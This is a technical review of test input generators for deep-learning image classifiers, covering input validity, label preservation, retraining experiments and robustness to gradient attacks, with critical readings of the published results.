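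*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) separates two conditions for a fair test. A generated input is valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, and it preserves its label if that label is the same as the seed's. For example, a grey smear is invalid, while a 5 that has been changed into a clear 6 is valid but does not preserve its label.

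### Three ways to check

The check that takes the least work is a distance limit, but it can let through images whose meaning has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* describes deliberate attempts to produce such images by slightly altering MNIST digits. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. Within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, which DeepConcolic's designers also allowed, 21% of the images from an automated search and 26% of those made by hand succeeded. At 0.4, the shares were 37% and 88%. An ordinary generator should produce fewer such images because it doesn't aim for them.

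A distance limit can also reject good tests, since a small rotation changes many pixels but leaves a digit readable. The same researchers proved that this problem has no easy fix. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour, so finding such a distance is as hard as classification itself.

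A learned model of the training distribution estimates how typical an image is, and the tester rejects as invalid any image that scores below a threshold. This filter can reject readable images that are unusual and accept meaningless images made of familiar textures. The score also doesn't measure whether the label has changed.

The other checks are meant to approximate human judgement, but people disagree about unclear images. Discarding those disagreements removes a study's most doubtful cases and makes its images look more valid. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead reports how often evaluators answered "Unsure" and how well they agreed.

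### A generative model as the judge

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked the output of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic with a variational autoencoder, which estimates the probability of reconstructing each image. To set the threshold for valid inputs, they scored ordinary test images and images from an unrelated data set, and chose the value that best separated the two. They used Fashion-MNIST clothes as the unrelated set for MNIST, and CIFAR-10 for the house numbers in SVHN.

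They tested four networks on each data set. The table gives the share of generated MNIST images that the autoencoder judged invalid:

| Tool | Invalid images, MNIST |
|---|---|
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | Over 90% on all four networks |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 94% on LeNet-1, 63% on LeNet-5, under 1% on the others |
| DeepXplore, small dark patches | Under 1% |
| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% on the three LeNets, under 1% on the fourth network |
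| DeepConcolic | 100% |

On SVHN, the autoencoder rejected 9% to 20% of DLFuzz's images and again all of DeepConcolic's. The average rejection rate over all tools and networks was 42%.

These shares depend heavily on the model used to check validity. When Dola and colleagues repeated the check with another generative model, PixelCNN++, it rejected every MNIST image generated by DLFuzz, including those for the network where the autoencoder had rejected fewer than 1%. Both models had separated digits from clothes almost perfectly, but that task is easy and doesn't show whether a model can correctly classify a slightly altered digit as valid or invalid.

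They also examined whether coverage criteria can distinguish valid tests from invalid ones. On LeNet-1, the first 100 valid images from DLFuzz covered 46.2% of neurons and the first 100 invalid ones covered 44.2%, a difference of one neuron in 52. For DeepXplore, the figures were 69.2% and 67.3%. Across all networks, tools and four criteria, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. A third of those comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, and excluding them lowers the share to about 60%. Even so, maximising coverage does not steer a tool away from invalid images.

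To generate more valid inputs, the researchers added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective. The search then found 5.6 times as many valid inputs on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The researchers used the same autoencoder to decide which inputs were valid, so the result shows that the search can find inputs that meet the autoencoder's criterion, but not whether people would also consider them valid.

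### People as the judge

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people on a crowdsourcing platform to judge whether generated images were valid. They ran five generators: DeepXplore (adapted to test a single network), DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Feature Perturbations alters the early layers of an image-generating network, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as curves and moves their control points. Each tool produced 100 images of the digit 5 for MNIST and for SVHN, and each tool except DeepJanus produced 20 images of pizza for ImageNet. Two people labelled each image or marked it as outside the task.

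The first number in each cell is the percentage of images that people found valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their label. Both leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed.

| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81, 92 | 77, 79 | 90, 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100, 99 | 96, 50 | 100, 95 |
| SINVAD | 100, 58 | 90, 9 | 60, 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99, 54 | 81, 46 | 100, 100 |
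| DeepJanus | 100, 93 | 61, 9 | not run |

Images that no longer matched their original label were a bigger problem than unrecognisable ones. SINVAD's images of house numbers (SVHN) looked real to most assessors, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit, 5, so over 90% of the failures it reported on SVHN were false. The assessors disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of the SVHN images, depending on the tool, and half of SINVAD's ImageNet images.

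The study also compared these judgements with two automated validators, the autoencoder method of Dola and colleagues and a similar one called SelfOracle. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often, because people accepted about 88% of the images, averaged over tools and data sets.

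Among DeepXplore's MNIST images, the method of Dola and colleagues accepted all 18 that people rejected, and rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted. It also rejected 63% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, mainly because of faint noise in the background, although people could read every one. On ImageNet, both validators accepted everything, including SINVAD images that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. The 42% in the earlier study therefore measures how unusual the images were, and is a poor estimate of the share that people would reject. People did not judge DeepConcolic's images in either study.

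Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, checked whether better image generators solve the problem. They ran one genetic search in the latent spaces of an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion, which makes images by gradually removing noise), and had 364 people judge the results. This table follows the reported failures from the runs with the larger search step:

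| Data | Generator | Reported failures | Valid | Valid with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Autoencoder | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
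| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits, but even on CIFAR-10 fewer than half of the failures it caused came from valid tests. Some tools do far better. *DILLEMA* (2025), which combines diffusion with language models, reports that people gave the original label to 299 of 300 sampled images. Its driving scenes, however, kept the pedestrians in only 84.6% of cases, a figure based on 13 questions.

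An automated check can also pass its doubtful cases to a person. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 13 measures of similarity between an original image and its altered version. When the classifier's confidence is too low, a person labels a few of the remaining pairs and the classifier retrains. The method averaged 97% accuracy, at least 12.9% better than two methods that each use a single measure, given the same amount of human labelling.

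### Moving along the data manifold

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, try to avoid generating invalid images instead of filtering them out afterwards. Almost every random grid of pixels is noise, and the images that show a digit 1 form a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all grids. If a 1 were a plain line, its length and angle would be enough to specify it. Changing these slightly gives another 1, whereas changing pixels independently soon gives something else.

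The testing tool DeepWalk trains a GAN that also takes the class as an input, so each class has its own manifold. For each seed image, it searches for the latent vector from which the GAN best reproduces the image. It then moves that vector and generates a new image from it, which may show, for example, the same dog lying down or facing the other way. It keeps moves that raise a chosen coverage score and uses them to guide later ones. It discards points where a small step would change the image unusually sharply, since these are more likely to lie off the manifold.

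The case for separate manifolds rests on a limit on the valid share α of images from a generator that treats all classes as one continuous space:

α ≤ exp( −(D / 2L) · √(2 ln(Kβ)) )

K is the number of classes, β is the share of them that the images cover, D is the smallest distance between two classes, and L is a limit on how fast the image can change with the latent vector. A continuous generator must pass through the gaps between classes, where it produces images such as a 4 fused with a 9. Yuan and colleagues conclude that α is negligible for ImageNet, but this depends on D/2L, for which they give no value. With 1,000 classes, all covered, the upper bound on α is about 2% if D/2L is 1 and 69% if it is 0.1.

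"Provably valid" is also too strong a description of DeepWalk itself, because the proof cannot guarantee that a trained GAN has learned the true manifold. DeepWalk did best on two automatic scores that compare generated images with real photographs, but the researchers didn't ask people to label the images. Staying within a class also doesn't preserve every kind of label. In driving scenes, DeepWalk can bend the road, which changes the correct steering angle.

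They then retrained ResNet50 with each tool's failures added to the training data, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images:

| Failures added | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.77% | 76.15% |
| DeepWalk, all | 94.07% | 83.28% |
| DeepWalk, 2,000 (CIFAR-10) or 7,000 (ImageNet) | 93.96% | 80.75% |
| DeepHunter | 93.86% | 78.86% |
| TensorFuzz | 93.83% | 78.32% |
| DeepSmart | 93.73% | 72.90% |
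| DeepTest | 93.24% | 72.16% |

Training on images generated by DeepWalk raised ImageNet accuracy by 7.13 points, or by 4.60 points with about as many images as DeepHunter supplied. Training on images from DeepSmart, which alters one region of an image at a time, lowered accuracy by 3.25 points, and training on images from DeepTest, which can rotate and stretch an image repeatedly, lowered it by 3.99 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute these losses to images that no longer matched their labels.

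That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. DeepTest supplied only 614 ImageNet failures, while the data set held 100,000 images, so a four-point fall in accuracy is surprisingly large even if every label was wrong. TensorFuzz supplied only 783, and accuracy rose by more than two points. The researchers don't report an ImageNet run that retrained on the original images alone, so it is unclear how much of each change came from retraining itself.

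### How a false failure becomes label noise

Retraining on a false failure teaches the network a wrong answer. Training usually minimises −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the stated label y. Suppose a generator has turned a 4 into a clear 9, and the network classifies it as a 9 with 98% confidence, but the training label is still 4. The loss is high because the network is right, so training lowers the score for 9 and raises the score for 4. These changes are larger when the network is more confident in the correct answer.

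In the toy network, adding (0.57, 0.33) with label A moves the threshold from 0.25 to below 0.24, closer to the human threshold of 0.20. Adding (0.54, 0.36) with label A moves the threshold below 0.18, and the network then misclassifies inputs it used to classify correctly.

Selecting only failures greatly increases the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated images have changed their meaning, and the network labels 95% of images correctly. It fails on about 48 of the 950 unchanged images. It also labels about 48 of the 50 changed images correctly, but the oracle counts these as failures because it expects the original labels. Wrong labels therefore make up 5% of the generated images but half of the failures. If the network were 99% accurate, they would make up more than 80% of the failures. This fits an earlier human study cited by Riccio and Tonella, in which failures found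 in a better network were more likely to be invalid.

Adversarial training also uses wrong labels when its perturbation budget is large enough to change what an image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* reports that the more robust a model was to small changes, the more often it disagreed with people about images whose meaning had changed. Having people relabel the inputs that the model fails on would correct the labels, and a 4 that has become a 9 could then be used as a training image of a 9.

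### When unfamiliar inputs matter

Rejecting every test input outside the training distribution could hide dangerous failures. A network that classifies animals will label even a photograph of a car as an animal, and bad weather or an attacker can produce inputs unlike the training data. The same work on invariance defines robust classification as agreement with people on any input they can label, even a rare or unnatural one.

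The objection holds for inputs that people can still read. DLFuzz's noisy digits are unlike the training data, but their correct labels are clear, so a network that misclassifies them is wrong. Riccio and Tonella, however, consider such pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, since they rarely arise without an attacker or a faulty camera.

The objection also holds for unreadable inputs that the system may meet in use. Ghobari and colleagues worked with a company that adds artificial snow to photographs of power-grid equipment, and counted a white-out as invalid because even experts could not find an equipment fault in it. But real white-outs happen, and the safe response is to report that the camera can't see, so these images can test whether the system does that. Dola and colleagues suggest placing a detector in front of the network to reject unfamiliar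 inputs. They would test the detector on a wide range of inputs, but the network only on those the detector should accept. The objection fails for an image that has no correct label and could not occur in use, such as a photograph with snowflakes pasted across it at random.

An input that is worth testing can still be poor training data. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, retrained networks with 10,000 added failures. Failures from within the training distribution gave 10.05% higher accuracy than randomly chosen ones, while using only failures from outside it reduced accuracy by 54.62% on average. Berend measured accuracy on 2,000 other generated failures, whose labels came from the same kind of oracle, so some of those labels may have been wrong.

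## Retraining scored on inputs from the same generator

Berend trained networks on generated failures and scored them on other generated failures. Most designers who retrain a network on their own tool's output use a similar procedure, which *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) calls the testing-retraining pipeline. After retraining the network, they measure its accuracy on ordinary test images or on generated inputs held out of training.

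In the toy network, retraining can raise such a score to 100% and still leave other errors uncorrected. The network misclassifies the seed (0.6, 0.3) when a generator lowers x1 and raises x2, each by 0.03. Suppose that retraining on this failure lowers the constant in score B from 0.25 to 0.235 and changes nothing else. The tester then applies the same change to a second seed, (0.55, 0.25), which becomes (0.52, 0.28). Score A is 0.24 there, so the old network answers B and the new one correctly answers A. Accuracy on this held-out input has risen from 0% to 100%. But if 0.07 is added to both coordinates of the first seed, as brighter light might do, the new network still wrongly answers B, with scores of 0.30 for A and 0.315 for B.

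### DeepXplore and DLFuzz

DeepXplore retrained three LeNet digit classifiers, each already trained on 60,000 MNIST images. It added 100 of its generated images to the training data and trained for five more epochs (passes through the data). Other copies of the networks were given 100 randomly selected images or 100 adversarial examples instead. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more with DeepXplore's images than with the alternatives.

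Because every copy received the same number of images, the quantity of new data can't explain the difference. But no copy received ordinary augmented images. DeepXplore changed only the lighting in this experiment, so copies trained on 100 randomly brightened or darkened digits would have shown whether the search itself added anything.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues added 114 of DLFuzz's adversarial images to the training data of three MNIST networks and improved accuracy by up to 1.8% within five epochs. They report only the largest gain and describe no control group, so the extra epochs might account for some or all of it.

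Both results are surprisingly large for MNIST. LeNets often classify more than 98% of the test images correctly, which leaves less than two points to gain. An improvement of 1.8%, or a lead of 3% over another method, suggests that the networks started out less accurate than usual or that they were not scored on the standard test set. A network that has not finished learning will improve with almost any further training.

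### CAGFuzz and its 65/35 split

*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) held out part of the generated set for scoring. The tool splits a data set in half and trains a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that translate in opposite directions between two collections of images. Passing an image through both generators returns a close copy, and the small errors in the copy are the perturbation. The tool keeps the copies most similar to the original, as measured by a separate network, and then keeps those that raise neuron coverage.

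These copies do not necessarily cause errors. In a separate test with 2,000 altered images per data set, 894 of the MNIST images and 284 of the CIFAR-10 images caused errors.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the networks on the original training data plus 65% of the generated images, then tested them on the original test set plus the other 35%. On CIFAR-10, the original VGG-19 network classified 77.26% of the clean test images correctly, and 75.86% with generated images added. After retraining, it reached 95.96%. VGG-16 went from 86.72% to 97.25%, a gain of 10.53 percentage points. They report this as an improvement of 12.14%, which is the relative increase.

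The combined score doesn't show how much accuracy on ordinary photographs changed. If VGG-19 still classified 77.26% of them correctly and got every generated image right, the generated images would have to make up at least 82% of the test for the total to reach 95.96%. If they made up less, accuracy on the photographs must have risen too, perhaps by far more than one would expect from training on barely visible changes.

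Near-duplicates are a possible explanation. CAGFuzz makes several copies of each original, all meant to look just like it. Zhang and colleagues describe dividing the generated images but do not mention keeping all copies of one original in the same set. If copies were split between sets, a network could classify a held-out copy correctly because it had trained on another copy of the same photograph.

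Another experiment in the CAGFuzz paper has a better control, partly by accident. Each network received an equal number of new images from CAGFuzz, FGSM, DeepXplore or DeepHunter and trained for five epochs. CAGFuzz produced the highest final accuracy. The paper found no public version of DeepHunter, so it substituted the eight image transformations that DeepHunter uses. The DeepHunter group therefore received something close to ordinary augmentation, the comparison missing from the DeepXplore and DLFuzz experiments.

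They also trained networks on very small data sets, adding one generated image for each original. With 100 MNIST images alone, LeNet-1's accuracy was 59%. It rose to 72.6% with CAGFuzz's images and to 70.6% with FGSM images made for LeNet-1, but only to 66.6% and 68.6% with FGSM images made for the other two LeNets. The test set had just 40 images, so each image is worth 2.5 points and CAGFuzz's 2-point lead over FGSM means little. A more consistent result is that FGSM images helped most when made for the network being trained, which held for all six networks, three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10.

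### FuzzInsight

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) is a much larger study. Its fuzzer, a modified DeepHunter, changes brightness and contrast and adds effects such as fog, rain and motion blur. It has no limit on pixel distance because it is meant to simulate weather and camera faults rather than an attacker.

Seven coverage criteria guided the fuzzer. Three were neuron, multisection and boundary coverage. The other four measure how unusual an input's activations are in the network's final layer. Two are likelihood-based and distance-based surprise, and a third adjusts the distance for the spread of each class. The simplest, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), measures how far inputs lie from the centre of their class.

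The researchers combined each criterion with three rules for choosing the next image to mutate: TensorFuzz's (newest first), DeepHunter's (least used first) and their own, Equalized Sampling. Equalized Sampling limits how many times the fuzzer can mutate descendants of one original image, with a default of about 100. This made 84 combinations across four data sets, and the researchers ran each combination for 15,000 iterations.

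For each criterion, they retrained the network on the failures found with it and scored the result on failures found with other criteria. The table gives averages over the criteria:

| Data | Network | Original accuracy, clean images | Accuracy on failures, before | Accuracy on failures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 98.98% | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| SVHN | Spatial transformer | 92.83% | 7.12% | 68.63% |
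| GTSRB, German traffic signs | Spatial transformer | 99.69% | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | VGG-16 | 74.00% | 0.39% | 85.44% |

The average gain was 77.53 percentage points, and clean accuracy changed little. Vekariya and colleagues summarise the loss in clean accuracy as 0.37 points on average and 2.35 at most, but their detailed results include losses of up to 3.1 points on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by more than 3.6 points.

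The choice of criterion made only a modest difference to these gains, but a run took about two hours on average with LSCD and more than two days with multisection coverage.

The rule for choosing images mattered far more than the coverage criterion. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on held-out failures rose by 84.05 points with Equalized Sampling, about 77 with DeepHunter's rule and about 24 with TensorFuzz's. TensorFuzz's rule also reduced clean accuracy by 42.77 points. It had found failures from only 10.3% of the available seeds, against 99.4% for Equalized Sampling. The researchers conclude that retraining needs failures from many different seeds, and that the criterion matters little when those are available. Yang and colleagues similarly found that failures that raise coverage are no better for retraining than other failures.

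*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* presents CLOVER, a fuzzer that also spreads its selected tests as evenly as possible over the seeds. Its robustness improvement was 67% to 129% greater than ADAPT's in the same pipeline. However, CLOVER also favors tests that score highly on its own confidence measure, so the even spread may not be the main reason for its lead.

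### How the choice of test images affects FuzzInsight's results

The "before" scores are close to zero because the fuzzer kept only images that the original network got wrong. A second network trained on the same data from different starting weights would probably get some of them right without training on any generated images. The gain of 77.53 points therefore exaggerates the benefit of retraining, and the final accuracy is more informative.

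The held-out failures also share their seed images with the training failures. Every run started from the same correctly classified test images and used the same transformations. With Equalized Sampling on CIFAR-100, any two runs had at least 98.8% of their seed images in common. The retrained network may therefore have learned to recognise particular photographs as well as to cope with fog or blur.

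This overlap also complicates the comparison of selection rules. Two TensorFuzz runs that each use a tenth of the seeds may share few of them, so the network would be scored mostly on unfamiliar photographs. The smaller gain could come from less varied training images, as Vekariya and colleagues conclude, or from less overlap between training and scoring.

Clean accuracy has a related problem, since the researchers measured it on the test set that had supplied the seeds. Training on altered copies of those images could hide a loss of accuracy on new ones. This overlap can't directly explain the gain on CIFAR-100, though, because the network already classified every seed correctly. To gain 3.6 points, it had to correct at least 360 of the 2,600 test images it had previously missed, none of which was a seed. The 7,400 seeds may have served as extra training images, in addition to the original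 40,000.

The study has no control group trained on the same photographs with fog, blur and the other effects applied at random, so it can't show how much of the gain required a search for failures.

### Familiar and unfamiliar changes

If the training and scoring inputs are generated from different originals, a large gain in accuracy would show that the network had learned to handle the kind of change the generator makes. This is useful when the same change occurs in use. For example, a road-sign classifier will encounter fog, poor light and motion blur, so its accuracy on simulations of these is relevant if the simulations resemble the real conditions closely enough.

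In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, using a different distortion for each network. Each network consistently outperformed people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to people.

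Training on more kinds of distortion did not make networks generalise well to an unseen kind. The researchers trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one type of noise. Accuracy on the missing type was about 11% to 14%, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) cites this failure and presents a method that improves robustness to distortions without training on distorted images.

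Gains do spread to changes that look similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity by the average shift f(t) that a change t causes in a network's last hidden layer. The distance between a set of training changes and a corruption used for testing is

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean of f(c)‖

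Here a runs over samples of the training changes, and the mean is over samples c of the corruption. A set of training changes is therefore close to a corruption if even one sampled change resembles that corruption. Across 512 training schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error rate, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image during training helped with motion blur, even though the training included no explicit blur.

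Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from corruptions unlike those in the standard one. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, had lowered the error rate on the standard ImageNet benchmark from 58.1% to 49.3%, but on the new benchmark it lowered it only from 57.7% to 56.6%. AugMix, which combines many kinds of change, kept more of its benefit. It lowered the error rate from 58.1% to 49.2% on the standard benchmark and from 57.7% to 52.4% on the new one.

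FuzzInsight scores the retrained model on failures found with a different coverage criterion. This is a weaker test than changing the transformations, which stay the same. It gives little evidence about how the model handles camera faults that the fuzzer doesn't simulate, and even less about how it handles an attacker. An attacker can choose a different kind of change and search for one that works against the retrained model, whereas the fuzzer found the held-out failures by searching against the model before retraining.

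### Controls that would strengthen the result

*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) describes a retraining experiment with several of the missing controls. It fine-tunes networks for 40 epochs and allows only one new example per seed. One comparison network trains on the full original data. Two others train on half of it and replace the rest, one with PGD examples and the other with images given ordinary colour and geometric changes. All the networks train on the same amount of data, so neither extra epochs nor extra images can explain a difference between them.

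An experiment that scores a network on its generator's own inputs would also need to separate the originals and test the new weights. A stronger design would

1. divide the original images into training and scoring groups before generating anything, so that no photograph appears in both;
2. train comparison networks for equally long, one on the original data alone and one with the same number of images altered at random by the same transformations;
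3. report accuracy on clean and generated images separately;
4. leave at least one dissimilar kind of change out of training and score the network on it;
5. repeat the training several times, and have people check a sample of the generated labels;
6. run the generator again on the retrained network, with the same budget and time limit.

Rerunning the generator after retraining can give a very different result from retesting on its old failures. In the toy example, retraining raised the score on held-out failures from 0% to 100%. But the smallest L-infinity change that makes the first seed fail rose only from 0.025 to 0.0325, so the same generator would find a new failure if allowed changes of up to 0.035.

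## Retraining scored against independent attacks

Rerunning a generator on a retrained network will find only the kinds of failure that the generator can produce. An independent attack, one that was not used to generate the retraining samples, shows whether retraining also protects against other kinds of failure.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a fixed set of failures gives this protection. Adversarial training tries to lower the highest loss within the budget, and where that highest loss lies depends on the weights. Let δ₀ be the change that gives the highest loss on input x under the original weights θ₀. At best, the fixed set contains x + δ₀ for each seed. For any new weights θ,

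L(θ, x + δ₀, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

because δ₀ is only one of the changes that the budget allows. The two sides are equal at θ₀, but retraining moves the weights away from θ₀. It lowers the left side, and the right side can stay high or even rise.

Suppose that retraining on the toy failure (0.57, 0.33) turned h1 into ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.62) and changed nothing else. Score A would be 0.28 for both the seed and the old failure, and score B 0.25, so the network would label both correctly. But score A now falls when x1 and x2 both fall, so a new FGSM step of 0.03 from the seed leads to (0.57, 0.27), where score A is 0.22 and the label changes to B. The original network labelled that input correctly. Accuracy on the old failure has risen from 0% to 100%, but the smallest change that causes an error has shrunk from 0.025 to 0.015. Training would rarely change a neuron this much,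 but an image has thousands of coordinates, so new failures can appear in many more directions.

### Coverage-guided samples against PGD

Yan and colleagues compared coverage-guided testing with gradient attacks on eight networks: three LeNets for MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and three small networks for SVHN. They drew on four coverage-guided projects (DeepXplore, DeepGauge, DeepHunter and surprise adequacy) and two gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

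The evaluation began with 1,000 images per network generated by DeepHunter and 1,000 by PGD. PGD fooled seven of the networks on at least 99.8% of images and VGG-16 on 88.7%. DeepHunter's success rate ranged from 61.7% to 94.4%, and its changes were larger and more visible. On MNIST, its average L-infinity change was 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.3 for PGD. On SVHN, the averages were about 0.7 for DeepHunter and 0.031 for PGD.

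DeepHunter's rotations inflate these distances and so exaggerate the difference. DeepHunter's CIFAR-10 distances are above 3, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the hundredfold gap there may come from a difference in scale.

The researchers then tested whether increasing the coverage of the training data makes a network more robust. They added adversarial examples in ten batches of 250, choosing those that raised coverage most, and trained a network on each enlarged set. Coverage grew, but none of 11 measures of the network's resistance to attack improved steadily. Across all the networks, every correlation between a coverage criterion and one of these measures was between -0.4 and 0.4. Gradient attacks also remained almost 100% successful when the researchers limited how much the attacks could change coverage.

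The final experiment compared retraining on coverage-guided tests with adversarial training that used PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from the original network in brackets:

| Network | Retrained: clean | Retrained: DeepHunter images | Retrained: PGD | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: DeepHunter images | Adversarially trained: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
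| LeNet-1, MNIST | 98.7 (+0.1) | 90.3 (+2.4) | 0 (0) | 97.6 (−1.1) | 91.3 (+3.4) | 19.2 (+19.2) |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 98.7 (+0.1) | 90.1 (+2.3) | 0 (0) | 96.9 (−1.7) | 88.9 (+1.1) | 9.6 (+9.6) |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7 (−0.3) | 91.0 (+1.1) | 0 (0) | 97.0 (−2.0) | 90.1 (+0.2) | 30.5 (+30.3) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10.0 (−82.8) | 9.9 (−47.4) | 10.0 (+8.8) | 87.8 (−5.0) | 55.9 (−1.4) | 40.9 (+39.7) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 75.4 (−16.4) | 60.5 (+1.4) | 0.1 (+0.1) | 86.7 (−5.0) | 57.5 (−1.7) | 36.6 (+36.6) |
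| Network 1, SVHN | 94.0 (+4.3) | 83.0 (+6.9) | 0 (0) | 85.8 (−3.9) | 71.3 (−4.8) | 46.6 (+46.6) |
| Network 2, SVHN | 91.6 (+3.8) | 77.7 (+5.9) | 0.1 (+0.1) | 81.7 (−6.1) | 66.7 (−4.8) | 44.6 (+44.6) |
| Network 3, SVHN | 94.3 (+1.7) | 84.5 (+5.1) | 1.1 (+1.1) | 87.7 (−4.9) | 74.1 (−5.2) | 50.6 (+50.6) |

Retraining on coverage-guided tests raised accuracy on DeepHunter's images for seven of the eight networks, but none of those seven classified more than 1.1% of images correctly under PGD. The eighth, VGG-16, failed to train. Its accuracy was about 10% on everything, which a network with ten labels would get by always giving the same answer, so its gain of 8.8 points under PGD does not indicate robustness.

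Adversarial training gave every network some protection against PGD. On MNIST the protection was weak, at 9.6% to 30.5%, compared with more than 89% for the best network of Mądry and colleagues. The LeNets are small, and Yan and colleagues say it was difficult to make adversarial training converge.

Yan and colleagues conclude that training with PGD does not protect a network against coverage-guided inputs, but their results support this only for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. The three MNIST networks improved slightly, and LeNet-1 gained more accuracy on DeepHunter's images from adversarial training than from retraining on coverage-guided tests. On SVHN, accuracy fell about as much on clean images as on DeepHunter's, so adversarial training may have lowered accuracy generally rather than made the network particularly weak against DeepHunter.

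The DeepHunter columns are harder to interpret than the PGD ones because the source of the retraining samples is unclear. The paper lists DeepXplore and surprise adequacy as the sources when it describes the experiment, but refers to DeepHunter when it discusses the results. If DeepXplore generated the samples, the gains of a few points show a modest benefit against a different generator.

The changes in the table imply that the original LeNets classified about 88% to 90% of these images correctly, so the images must also differ from those in the first experiment, in which DeepHunter fooled the LeNets at least 84.3% of the time. The high starting accuracy left little room for improvement, unlike in FuzzInsight, which scored its networks only on failures.

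### Choosing tests for their value in training

Some researchers responded by changing how they choose the tests. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that tests with a high loss are useful for retraining, since adversarial training works by lowering the highest losses. But raw losses are hard to compare across seeds, because a network is much less confident on some images than on others. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how close a test's loss is to the highest loss around its own seed.

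Let x₀ be the seed, x′ the test and g the gradient of the loss at x′. For an L-infinity budget, the first-order loss is

FOL(x′) = max over ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨x − x′, g⟩ = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x₀, g⟩

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This estimates how much more the loss could rise if the test moved elsewhere within the budget. A value of zero means that a small step cannot raise it further.

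If the loss in the toy network is score B minus score A, its gradient near the seed is (−1, +1). With a budget of 0.03, FOL is 0.06 at the seed, 0.03 halfway to the failure, and zero at (0.57, 0.33), where the attack has used the whole budget.

Many testing tools limit L2 distance instead, and for them the paper gives FOL as ε · ‖g‖₂. This formula is wrong except at the seed, because it leaves out the term for the distance already moved. In the toy network it gives about 0.042 everywhere near the seed, even where the loss has reached its maximum. The formula measures how steep the loss is, but the loss can still be steep at the maximum if the budget prevents the test from moving further.

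RobOT has two rules for choosing tests. One divides the range of FOL values into equal sections and takes the same number of tests from each. The other takes half from the lowest values and half from the highest. RobOT's fuzzer follows gradients much as DLFuzz does, but replaces the coverage term with FOL. It saves a failing image if its FOL is the highest so far or almost zero.

Wang and colleagues compared their selection rules with DeepGini, which prefers inputs that the network is unsure about. If p_c is the probability that the network gives to label c, the DeepGini score is

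1 − Σ over c of p_c²

DeepGini gives an input a score of 0.5 when two labels are equally likely, and about 0.04 when their probabilities are 98% and 2%. RobOT's rules led to larger gains than DeepGini in almost every comparison.

That result is less impressive when compared with random selection. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* compares the rules with random selection on four networks, using three pools of failing tests and seven sample sizes. RobOT's rule of sampling every section beat random selection in 39 of the 84 comparisons, and its rule of taking both ends did so in 12. DeepGini did worse than random selection in all 84.

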